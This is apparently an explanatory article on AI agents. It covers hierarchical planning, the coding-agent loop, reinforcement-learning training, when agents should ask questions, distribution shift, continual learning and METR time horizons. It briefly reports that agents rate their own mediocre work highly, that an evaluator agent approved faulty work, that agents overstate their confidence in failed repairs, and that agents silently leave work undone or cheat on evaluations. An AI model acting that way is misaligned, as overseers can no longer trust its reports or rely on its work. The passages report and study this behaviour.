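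The planner's speed comes largely from its methods for breaking up tasks, which people write. In 2000 the organisers of an international planning competition disqualified a planner called SHOP because faults in its hand-written knowledge led to plans that did not solve the problems. People then disputed whether giving a planner such knowledge was cheating. It is fair to ask how much of the planning the machine has done if somebody has already written down how to break up every task.

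Sutton and colleagues brought hierarchy into reinforcement learning with options. An option consists of a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. For example, the option "open the door" can start only where there is a door. Its policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and the option stops when the door is open. A higher-level policy chooses among options as if they were single actions. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) still describes options as a standard framework.

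Sutton and colleagues' main example is a grid of four rooms joined by hallway cells, with a reward for reaching a goal cell. The planner estimates each cell's value by repeatedly updating it from the cells it leads to. When the planner used only one-cell moves, accurate values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per pass, so most cells still had a value of zero after two passes. The researchers then gave it eight options instead, each leading from anywhere in a room to one of that room's two exits. Two passes were now enough to value the whole grid accurately when the goal was in a hallway. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the planner needed the one-cell moves as well, and four passes gave a close approximation everywhere.

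Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that the example is favourable. They built the options in by hand, and every route between rooms has to go through a hallway. Badly chosen options can slow planning down. Sutton and colleagues also showed that an agent does better if it can drop an option partway through whenever switching has a higher expected value than carrying on.

### The loop in a language-model agent

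A language-model agent generates its next action as text, usually without hand-written methods or a table of values. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The software around the model, known as the harness, assembles a prompt and runs the model on it. The output is either a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder, or a message to the user. If it is a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. This can happen hundreds of times for one user request. The loop stops when the model produces a message, which may report finished work or ask a question. The harness handles both in the same way.

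The prompt already contains many human choices before the user's request is added. These include general instructions, a list of tools, the folders the agent may change, and rules about when the agent needs permission.

Suppose the invoice fault affects only invoices issued in the evening, which carry the next day's date. The table shows how the agent works through the job and separates the agent's choices from those that people made.

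| Step | What the agent does | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Read the goal | Connects the request with a bug report about evening invoices | The request itself |
| Plan | Sets four subgoals: reproduce the fault, find the cause, repair it, run the tests | Whether to provide a planning tool |
| Call a tool | Creates a test invoice for 9 p.m. | Which tools and files the agent can use |
| Observe | Finds tomorrow's date on the test invoice | How the harness returns results |
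| Revise | Gives up its first guess, the page template, finds that the server uses Greenwich time, and converts the time to the customer's time zone | The limit of fifty rounds |
| Store notes | Records the cause and the remaining subgoals in a file | Whether notes last beyond the session |
| Hand over a part | Starts a second agent to look for the same fault in receipts | Whether it may start other agents |
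| Check | Runs the tests, finds that the monthly report now fails, narrows the repair and tests again | Most of the tests |
| Stop | Summarises the change | That the programmer must approve it |

The programmer set the goal and the limits, and the agent made the remaining decisions. One of them was not purely technical. The request did not specify whether an invoice should use the date at the customer's location or the company's, and the agent chose the customer's.

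On longer jobs, developers often assign planning and checking to separate agents. An Anthropic engineering post describes a system with a planner, a generator that writes the code and an evaluator that tests it. The planner turned a one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games into a plan with 16 features, including music and shareable links that nobody had asked for. The engineer had instructed the planner to be ambitious, so the extra features don't show that the system set its own goals. The engineer also told it to avoid detailed technical decisions, because an early mistake would affect everything built on top of it.

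Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agreed on written criteria for what would count as done. One stage had 27 criteria. The engineer separated the two roles because agents tended to rate their own work highly even when it was plainly mediocre. The evaluator was also lenient at first, finding real faults but approving the work anyway, until the engineer had revised its instructions several times. A single agent given the same request produced a game whose characters did not respond to the controls. The three agents together produced a game that worked, but it cost more than twenty times as much. This is one comparison on one task, so it only illustrates what the extra checking can do.

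With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer could remove the division into stages, although the planner was still useful. People wrote SHOP's task breakdowns by hand. In agents, the work of breaking down tasks moved first into the harness and then partly into the model.

Long jobs also need notes, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that it is hard to know which details later steps will need. Its system therefore keeps a complete log outside the model's input, where the agent can look up earlier events. The system also lets one model direct work in several separate computing environments. A talk published by AI Engineer (2026), a developers' conference, describes simpler aids: a progress file, a version history, and a list showing which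 features pass their tests.

### How training produces this behaviour

Agents learn to investigate problems, try solutions and check the results largely by practising on tasks that a computer can mark. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), such a task consists of a precise description, a program that runs, and a set of tests. A repair is correct only if it passes all the tests. The tasks are made from past code changes recorded in real software projects. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using agents to turn such changes into training tasks.

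The reward now usually depends on the result of a whole attempt. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which the model has to inspect logs, run tests, edit files and submit a repair. *One to More, More to One* (2026) recounts that SWE-RL, a 2025 project, instead rewarded repairs for their similarity to a known one. When the reward depends on the result, a repair that differs from the known one can also earn the full reward.

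In a common form of this training, the model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt *i* gets a reward *R*ᵢ, and the training program subtracts the group's average *R̄*:

*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − *R̄*

It then adjusts the weights to make the actions in attempts with a positive *A*ᵢ more likely and those in attempts with a negative *A*ᵢ less likely. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempts get +0.75 and the others get −0.25. If the successful attempts ran the tests before finishing and most of the others did not, the model will run tests more often, even though nobody wrote a rule telling it to.

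If all eight attempts fail, every *A*ᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, so it needs to succeed sometimes before this method can improve it. Late and rare rewards therefore remain a problem, and *One to More, More to One* cites research on how rare rewards and long tasks affect the stability of learning.

Imitation can provide that starting point. In *ExecCritic* (2026), a model first learned a basic software-testing routine from examples, and reinforcement learning then favoured tests that gave stronger evidence about whether the program worked. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) used reinforcement learning alone, on about 6,000 examples, and raised a small model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults, from 41.8% to 56.4%. Given the model's starting score, the training strengthened an ability it already had.

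This approach depends on the quality of the tests. KAT-Coder's developers found that careless checks could accept a task whose tests never ran. They also deleted each project's history so that the agent could not look up the original repair. Beam's developers had a separate judge check whether the tests enforced the requested behaviour. Even so, a repair can pass every test without being what the user wanted.

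Precise descriptions make tasks easy to grade, but users rarely write them. Training an agent only on complete descriptions, with no one to ask for clarification, would do little to teach it to notice when something is missing.

### When to stop and ask

An agent that is unsure what the user meant can treat asking as one more possible action. Let *p* be the probability that it has misread the request, *L* the cost of acting on the misreading, and *c* the cost of the question. It should ask if

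*pL* > *c*

Suppose an agent is about to start a 40-hour job, and there is a 5% chance that it has misunderstood the goal so badly that all the work will be wasted. The expected loss is 0.05 × 40 = 2 hours, so a ten-minute question is well worth asking. The break-even probability is ten minutes divided by 40 hours, or about 0.4%, so the agent should start without asking only if it is more than about 99.6% sure that it has understood the goal.

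This treats an hour of computer time as equal to an hour of the user's time, which it usually isn't. The expected waste of computer time is twelve times as long as the time the user would spend on the question. If the user's time is worth more than twelve times as much as the computer's, the question isn't worth asking, unless it also matters that the user would get the right result 40 hours late.

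Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a more general rule. The agent estimates how well its best action would turn out given what it believes now, *V*(*b*), and how well it would do on average after hearing the answer to a question *q*, *V*ₚₒₛₜ(*b*, *q*). It asks the best available question if

*V*ₚₒₛₜ(*b*, *q*) − *V*(*b*) > *c*

The simpler rule assumes that the answer would remove all doubt and that the agent would otherwise act on the likelier interpretation. In the general version, a question has no value if no answer would change what the agent does, however much uncertainty it would resolve. In tests that included medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

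*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) points out that asking is less valuable when the user can easily correct the agent afterwards. If the user will look at the work after two hours and would spot the mistake, *L* falls from 40 hours to two. The expected loss is then six minutes, and the agent should proceed without asking. In a test of household planning, the paper's method satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions.

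The timing of a question also matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld part of the instructions from agents and supplied it at set points in the work. On one group of tasks, agents that never received a missing part of the goal had a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. Supplying it a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%. Supplying it 30% of the way through raised it only to 50%, and by 70% there was no benefit. Supplying missing inputs, such as which data source to use, still helped until about halfway through. An agent should therefore clarify the goal at the start, but it can explore before asking about inputs.

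### Why the probability is hard to estimate

An agent cannot directly find out the *p* in this rule. Nobody can list everything a user might mean, so in the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, a language model proposes some possible intentions and scores how well each fits the conversation. Any intention the model doesn't propose gets zero probability. For example, an invoice agent that has considered only the customer's time zone has no reason to ask which time zone to use. More reasoning does not necessarily help. When the researchers increased the reasoning effort of ordinary reasoning agents, the agents asked fewer questions.

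A model's stated confidence is also unreliable. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents estimate whether repairs to 100 software faults would work. When reviewing finished repairs, agents built on Gemini 3 Pro predicted a 77% success rate on average, but only 22% of the repairs worked. For one plausible one-line repair, which failed, an agent estimated an 85% chance of success. An agent instructed to look for bugs estimated 25% after noticing that the program would still leave a new field out of its output. These figures concern whether a repair works, not whether the agent has understood the request, but they are a reason to distrust stated confidence in general.

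Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, separates the two kinds of doubt. An agent may be unsure because a shop sells many similar shirts, or because the user never mentioned a size, and only the second problem calls for a question. Agents that reported the two separately made better decisions about when to ask. However, half the tasks in these tests were deliberately incomplete, so the results can't show whether an agent can tell a 5% risk from one below 0.4%, as the 40-hour example requires.

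Training can improve an agent's decision about whether to ask a question, but asking more often does not ensure better decisions. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent that asked questions in response to 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether a question was necessary in 84% of all cases. Other methods that asked about as often differed considerably in how well they judged this. Unnecessary questions waste the user's effort and can fill the agent's input with irrelevant answers, as *Asking What Matters* (2026) notes. The harness may also affect how often agents ask. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) conjectures that an explicit tool for asking makes questions more likely. When agents in that study stopped without acting, they nearly always asked a question or silently left the work undone, rather than refusing the task.

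A precise estimate of the risk matters only when the two sides of the rule are close. For the 40-hour job, asking is right whether the risk is 1% or 10%. A developer can therefore require the agent to confirm the goal before any job of that length, without relying on the agent's estimate.

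## How does machine learning let a system adapt when its surroundings change?

An agent can ask its user about a missing detail, but sometimes neither knows that conditions have changed since the model was trained. Machine learning normally relies on new cases resembling the training examples and occurring about as often. A distribution shift occurs when new cases differ from the training examples in either way. A system can correct for some shifts using only the incoming data, but others can't be detected until someone supplies the right answers for the new cases.

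### Three kinds of change

Let *x* be an input, such as a patient's symptoms, and *y* the correct answer, such as whether the patient has a certain disease. P(*x*) is how often each input occurs, and P(*y*) is how often each answer is the correct one. A model tries to estimate P(*y* given *x*), the probability of an answer once the input is known. P(*x* given *y*) is the probability of an input once the answer is known, such as how likely people with the disease are to have certain symptoms. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) classifies shifts by which of these four quantities change.

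| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, P(*x*) | P(*y* given *x*) | Twitter doubles the maximum length of a post, so a program that detects opinions meets longer texts |
| Label shift | The frequency of the answers, P(*y*) | P(*x* given *y*) | More people have pneumonia, with the same symptoms as before |
| Concept drift | The relation between input and answer | Sometimes P(*x*) | Users change their minds about which documents are relevant to them |

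Concept drift also occurs in medicine. Before 2020, doctors might have labelled certain hazy patches on a chest X-ray as bacterial pneumonia. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) points out that the same patches might now count as COVID-19 pneumonia. A change of place can also cause concept drift. In an example from *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), whether an article is local or world news depends on where the newspaper is.

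Label shift is easy to confuse with concept drift because both change P(*y* given *x*). During a pneumonia epidemic, a cough is more likely to mean pneumonia than it was before, but only because more people have the disease. Pneumonia still causes coughs at the same rate. In concept drift, the link between the disease and its signs changes. Label shift also has at least half a dozen names in the literature, which adds to the confusion.

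### The same test at two frequencies

Suppose a test detects a condition in 90% of the people who have it and gives a false alarm for 5% of those who don't. The table shows the test's results for 1,000 people when the condition becomes rarer and nothing else changes.

| | 20% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 18 |
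| False alarms | 40 | 49 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 180/220 = 82% | 18/67 = 27% |

The general formula is Bayes' theorem. If *s* is the share of cases the test catches, *f* the false-alarm rate and *q* the frequency of the condition, then

P(condition given alarm) = *sq* / (*sq* + *f*(1 − *q*))

Although the test works exactly as well as it did in the laboratory, a doctor who learned to trust four alarms in five will be wrong about most of them.

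### Correcting for a new frequency

A clinic can discover this shift without testing anyone again by another method. The share of people who set off an alarm is *a* = *sq* + *f*(1 − *q*), which rearranges to

*q* = (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The alarm rate has fallen from 22% to 6.7%, so the new frequency is *q* = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02. The clinic has estimated this from the alarms alone. Epidemiologists used an estimator of this kind as early as 1966.

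The next step is to reweight the old probabilities. Each answer's weight is its new frequency divided by its old one, which gives 0.02/0.20 = 0.1 for having the condition and 0.98/0.80 = 1.225 for not having it. An alarm used to mean an 82% chance of the condition and an 18% chance of its absence. Multiplying these by the weights gives 0.082 and 0.22, and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives 27% and 73%.

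This corrects the probability and any decision that depends on it, such as whether to treat a patient at once or order a second test, but it does not remove the 49 false alarms. If the model produces a graded score, its operator can reduce them by raising the score needed for an alarm. Developers can also retrain the model on the old examples, counting each one according to its weight.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extended the method to any number of possible answers and proved that its estimates converge on the true frequencies as the data grow. The method requires that the inputs that go with each answer are the same as before, that every answer occurred in training, and that the model can tell the answers apart. With two answers, the last condition means that *s* and *f* must differ. If they are nearly equal, the formula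 divides by a number close to zero, so a small error in the alarm rate causes a large error in the estimated frequency.

When the conditions hold, correcting for the shift makes estimates much more accurate. González and colleagues varied the share of favourable reviews in a set of Amazon product reviews. When the share differed by 50 percentage points between training and use, estimating it by counting the reviews that a model classed as favourable produced an average error of about 17 points. The best correction reduced the error to less than three points. However, none of the methods they tried worked for every kind of shift.

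### Why concept drift needs new answers

Now suppose the condition affects 20% of people, as it did at first, but a new strain causes different symptoms and the test catches only 45% of cases. Among 1,000 people, the test gives 90 correct alarms and 40 false ones, so the alarm rate is 13%. The formula still uses the old detection rate of 90%, so it gives *q* = (0.13 − 0.05) / 0.85, or about 9%. The clinic would wrongly conclude that the condition had become about half as common.

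Both explanations predict the same alarm rate, so no amount of unlabelled data from this test can show which is right, but confirmed diagnoses can. If doctors examine 100 people known to have the condition and find that only 45 set off an alarm, the clinic can put the new value of *s* into the formula and recover the true 20%. González and colleagues conclude that dealing with concept drift requires a further phase of learning, possibly with new labelled examples. Other feedback, such as a user's correction or a program's failed tests, can serve the same purpose.

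Labels often arrive late, which makes it hard to know when to adapt. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) suggests watching the inputs in the meantime, since a change in them can be an early sign of concept drift. This works only if the drift also affects the inputs. If the tax authorities change which date an invoice must carry, the invoices and the programmer's requests may look the same as before. The coding agent would then need to see the new rule or a rejected invoice to detect the change.

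### What a system can change

A model may not need to change after deployment if its training was broad enough. For example, one trained on X-rays from fifty hospitals has a fair chance of coping with a fifty-first. This approach requires collecting varied examples and training on them in advance, and nobody can collect examples of conditions that don't exist yet. Broad training also can't overcome concept drift by itself, because a fixed model gives the same answer, or the same spread of answers, whenever the input is the same. Broad training can still help if the input reveals which conditions apply. For instance, a news classifier that also receives the newspaper's location can learn what counts as local in each town.

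Developers can also periodically retrain the whole model on recent data, and they don't have to start from scratch. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for language models of up to 10 billion weights. Developers raise the size of the training steps again and mix a little of the old text into the new, which keeps the loss of earlier ability close to negligible. Retraining requires computing power, testing and storage for the old data. Between versions, the model's knowledge becomes outdated, which matters much more for prices than for grammar because prices change faster.

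Weights can also change while the system is in use. After an action and some feedback, a training program computes an error *L* and moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces it:

*w* ← *w* − η∇*L*(*w*)

The gradient ∇*L* shows how the error depends on each weight, and η sets the step size. *CLaaS* (2026) describes online updates of this kind, which learn from the results of a model's own actions in deployment. Test-time training instead takes place before the model answers and needs no feedback. The program gives the model an exercise made from the input, such as predicting a hidden part of it, and uses the result to update the weights. This suits unfamiliar inputs but helps little under concept drift, because the exercise contains no information about how the correct answer has changed. Both methods use extra computing and can damage earlier learning. If each user's copy learns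 separately, the provider also has to store a different set of weight changes for each one.

In-context adaptation puts new facts, examples or instructions in the model's current input without changing its weights. It takes effect at once and is easy to undo, but the model has to process the extra text every time, and the effect lasts only as long as the text is there.

An external memory, such as the coding agent's file of notes, preserves such information. The software retrieves the notes that seem relevant to a later job and places them in the input. Hou and colleagues also count collections of reusable skills and revisable rules of behaviour as parts of this outer layer. A note has no effect if the software fails to retrieve it, and notes need upkeep because an outdated one may be worse than none.

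### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

In-context adaptation can also work outside language. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), which moves through simulated three-dimensional rooms and has to get objects into a particular arrangement. Each task has rules for what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish and leave a purple cube. The developers hid some of the rules, so the agent had to experiment.

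During training, AdA attempted each task up to six times in a row. The developers reset the room after every attempt but cleared the agent's memory only after the last one. Reinforcement learning therefore favoured weights that helped the agent use what it had learned in earlier attempts. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning because the agent acquires a way of learning as well as a set of skills. The tasks came from a pool of 25 billion, and an automatic procedure kept choosing those at the edge of the agent's current ability.

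AdA then faced 1,000 new tasks with its weights fixed. It scored higher on more than 80% of them when it had more attempts. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as fast as human players. Comparing their pace is more reliable than comparing their scores, because the human players complained of lag in the controls.

AdA adapted only within the range of its training. It failed a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, which was extremely rare in the training pool. Agents trained on 25 billion tasks did better than agents of the same size trained on 200 million. AdA could adapt quickly only after slow, expensive training. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) reports that a single training run took five weeks. Because the developers cleared the memory after each task, AdA could not use what it discovered in one task in the next.

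### Why new learning damages old learning

Storing discoveries in the weights would make them last, but it leads to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new sharply reduces performance on what the model learned before. A model with two weights is enough to show the mechanism:

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

Suppose the model has learned to give 2 for the input (1, 1), with both weights equal to 1. It now has to learn to give 3 for (1, 0). The second weight has no effect on this example, so training changes only the first weight, which rises to 3. The model now gives the right answer for (1, 0), but it gives 4 instead of 2 for (1, 1).

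Weights of 3 and −1 would satisfy both examples, and training on the two together would find them. The model forgets the old example because the new training leaves it out, even though the model could fit both. Limited capacity can also cause forgetting. If a third example requires an output of 5 for the input (0, 1), no pair of weights can satisfy all three. *Nested Learning* (2025), a paper from Google, emphasises this second cause and treats forgetting as a natural result of compressing experience into a limited network.

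The best-known remedy for missing examples is replay, which mixes old examples, or imitations of them, into the new training. Other methods give each task its own weights, or restrict updates to directions that interfere little with earlier tasks. A further group penalises changes to weights that mattered before:

*L*(*w*) = *L*ₙₑw(*w*) + λ Σ *F*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ,ₒₗd)²

*F*ᵢ measures how important weight *i* was for the earlier tasks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-weight model, suppose the error on the new task is (3 − *w*₁)² and both weights have importance 1. With λ = 0, the new answer is exact and the old one is off by 2. With a very large λ, the old answer barely changes and the new one is off by nearly 2. With λ = 1, *w*₁ settles at 2, and both answers are off by 1.

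This is the trade-off between keeping old learning (stability) and taking in new learning (plasticity). The penalty only splits the error between the two. Replay does better in this example because it gives the training program the old answer, and a solution exists that fits both examples.

Large language models forget too. In their survey, Hou and colleagues cite a study in which knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as models went through further training. The decline was greater in larger models, at least between one and seven billion weights. Other research in the survey found that some of the knowledge that seemed lost was still in the network, but the model no longer applied it properly to the task.

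### Models that write their own training material

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tried to make weight updates more effective by letting a model write its own training text. In their system, SEAL, the model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit. A training program updates the model's weights using the self-edit, and the model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning rewards the self-edits that lead to the best answers, so the model gradually learns to write more useful ones.

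Before any update, a model with seven billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%. Training on the passage together with implications the model wrote itself gave 39.7% before reinforcement learning and 47.0% after it. Adding the implications and learning to write better ones thus each contributed about half of the gain over training on the passage alone. Using implications written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%. When the model learned 200 passages together, SEAL's score was 43.8%.

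The researchers also tested a smaller model on visual puzzles, where a self-edit specified how to vary the training examples and which training settings to use. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of the self-edits led to a correct solution, up from 20%. The test was modest, using eight puzzles that the researchers had chosen because the model could solve them with the right settings. A configuration designed by people solved all eight.

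SEAL did not solve continual learning, because the model's performance on earlier passages gradually declined as it took in new ones. Each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, and the method needed questions with known answers for every passage. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program by which a system modifies itself. In SEAL, a self-edit can only supply training data and settings to an update procedure that people have fixed.

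*Nested Learning* proposes a change to the network's design, treating a model as a set of nested learning processes that each update at their own frequency. Ordinary language models have roughly two speeds, since their context changes with every word and their weights stay fixed after release. The paper proposes a range of speeds in between, so that some parts of the network can follow recent events while slower parts keep older knowledge. The resulting design, called Hope, improved continual learning and the handling of long inputs. It addresses the conflict between stability and plasticity by assigning them to different parts of the network, but it does not remove the limit on capacity.

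### How well can a model store facts in 2026?

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (July 2026) measured forgetting fact by fact. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on twenty invented facts in sequence, starting each update from the weights left by the previous one. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They tested whether the model could use the facts as well as repeat them, for example by working out how to melt a piece of Zorvathine.

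When the training repeated each fact in two fixed wordings, the model answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly after training on the twentieth. When the training used 24 varied examples per fact, including paraphrases, questions and consequences, the model answered 46% correctly. With the relevant fact in its prompt, the original model answered 91% of questions acceptably, though the marking was more lenient. For individual facts, in-context adaptation is more reliable than these weight updates.

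A follow-up experiment showed that the damage depends on how the model learns the later facts. The researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more. The model could then answer 8–9% of questions about the first fact if the ten came as repeated statements, and 44–48% if they came as varied examples. How the model had learned the first fact made no clear difference. Teaching a fact carefully therefore doesn't protect it from a badly prepared series of later updates.

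Another remedy, training on text that the model itself generated, preserved more (27–31%) than training on a fixed set of answers from a teacher model (13%), but less than direct training on varied examples. A further remedy, forcing successive updates into more separate directions, made little difference. Even when the model failed every question about an earlier fact, the fact often left a trace. After training on repeated statements, a median of 69% of the initial rise in such a fact's probability remained. This fits the finding in Hou and colleagues' survey that a model can retain knowledge it can no longer use.

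### Different changes need different methods

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on one model, Qwen3-8B, under four kinds of change. Two methods rewrote the model's instructions without changing its weights, and four updated all the weights. The other two compressed information into small add-on components or temporary weight changes. The table gives the main results.

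| What changed | What worked | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| The subject: tool use, then finance, then biology | Self-distillation ended at or above the starting level in all three | Rewritten instructions improved finance by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of it during biology |
| Individual facts, from monthly copies of Wikipedia | Reinforcement learning took in new facts while largely preserving unchanged ones | Self-distillation halved the score on unchanged facts, from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
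| A slow, noisy trend in company reports from 2015 to 2020 | Self-distillation reached about 62% on later years, where guessing gives about 50% | Reinforcement learning lost accuracy on past and future years |
| A web application that the agent itself alters | Both a written playbook and training on successful examples | Success still fell as the chain of tasks grew longer |

Self-distillation trains a model on new material while pulling it towards the answers of its previous version. This helps when the past is still a good guide, as with a slow trend, but is a handicap when a fact has been replaced. In the Wikipedia test, self-distillation did badly both at learning new facts and at keeping old ones. A poorly suited method can therefore reduce both stability and plasticity instead of trading one for the other.

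Reinforcement learning depends on a reward that distinguishes good answers from bad ones. A revised fact provides a clear reward because the new answer is either right or wrong. The company reports provided a very weak reward because the task was to predict whether a share price would rise in the next 30 days, and a correct prediction is often luck. The results come from one fairly small model without extended reasoning, so the ranking of methods could change with a stronger model. But corrected facts would still provide a clearer reward than noisy trends, whatever the model's size.

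### What agents gain from stored experience

The web application test in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* is the closest of the four to an agent's ordinary work. In one chain of tasks, the agent had to create an e-mail label, rename it and then apply it to a message. A program checked the state of the application after each step instead of relying on the agent's report. Letting an agent with 32 billion weights consult a playbook of advice drawn from earlier attempts raised its success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%, without changing its weights.

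A smaller agent, with eight billion weights, instead learned from the successful attempts of a stronger one. Before this training, it never completed a chain of three or more steps. Afterwards, it completed 40% of the three-step chains, 20% of the five-step chains and 6.7% of the ten-step chains. It also did better than the larger agent on single tasks, even when that agent had its playbook. Written advice evidently can't replace every kind of training, especially when a model lacks the basic skill.

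*Learning on the Job* (2026) tested agents that learned from feedback after deployment by using a store of experience, while their weights stayed frozen. On 23 of its tasks, with four attempts at each, Mistral Large succeeded in 2 of 92 attempts without the store and in 22 with it. Claude Sonnet 5 improved less, from 13 successes to 19. Even with the store, both agents failed in most attempts.

Such results suggest that a system can immediately store a new fact, a user's preference or a lesson from a failed job in memory, where people can read, correct or delete it. Learning a skill that the model lacks altogether probably requires changing its weights.

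### What deployed systems do at the end of 2026

Systems built on language models mostly adapt in two ways, one slower than the other. Developers replace the weights when they release a new version, and between releases the surrounding software supplies new information through the context and memory. A coding agent that keeps a file of notes is a typical example. Hou and colleagues describe deployed models as going through successive versions, and they see research moving from the weights towards the surrounding software.

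Published research gives no sign that any leading general-purpose model updates its weights while people use it. O'Neill and colleagues still call continual learning a long-standing gap between language models and humans, and *Learning on the Job* is designed for agents whose weights cannot change. This evidence is indirect because companies disclose little about how they run their models, and outsiders who see only a model's answers can't easily tell a weight update from a new instruction or a stored note.

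Forgetting is one reason to be cautious about updating a released model. Another is that an update can invalidate approvals the model already has. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that losing these approvals is a more serious obstacle than computing time. After release, a model accumulates benchmark results, security reviews, compatibility tests and sometimes an outside body's approval, all of which refer to one exact set of weights. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning while the released file stays the same. The existing records would still match the file, but a reviewer who approved the model's behaviour would still want to know whether that behaviour had changed.

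Some narrower systems, such as recommenders, keep learning while in use. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (June 2026) reported that MVTec had developed a continual-learning feature for industrial image recognition, so that models can adapt when production changes. Factories suit this approach because they make a limited range of products, and manufacturers can check an updated model against parts whose condition they already know.

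Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied a similar problem using five years of Bosch maintenance data on 25 product configurations. Whenever a new configuration entered production, the model had to learn it without getting worse at the older ones, which were still running. Retraining on everything was often impractical because the machines produced too much sensor data to keep. Continual-learning methods predicted maintenance needs better than alternatives including ordinary further training and a separate model for each configuration. They also reduced cost-related measures by more than 40%.

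Periodic retraining and learning in use differ partly in speed. A company could collect feedback all day, train a new version overnight and release it in the morning, and users would notice little difference from a model that learned continuously. But the company could test the new weights before anyone relied on them and keep the old version in case they failed, whereas a model that updates itself after every conversation leaves no time for testing between updates and use.

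## How long and how difficult a task can AI now finish alone?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggested roughly measuring a goal's complexity by the time a person would need to achieve it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, has used this measure since March 2025. In its latest figures, the best public models succeed about half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours. Companies that track how agents perform on their own staff's work see similar success rates only on much shorter tasks. Forecasters disagree about which result better reflects what AI can do alone.

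### How METR derives a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take skilled humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data to another format takes about an hour. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies thirtyfold.

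To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do it as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it mostly uses experts' estimates.

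Each agent then attempts each task six times without help, and METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80%. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR reported a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, quotes both figures. Together they imply a *b* of about 0.8.

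The time horizon is based on how long a task takes a person, though people often take it to be how long an agent can run by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would, and that how long users leave them running is a separate matter. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. Debugging a complex system is a typical long task, because each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

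### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

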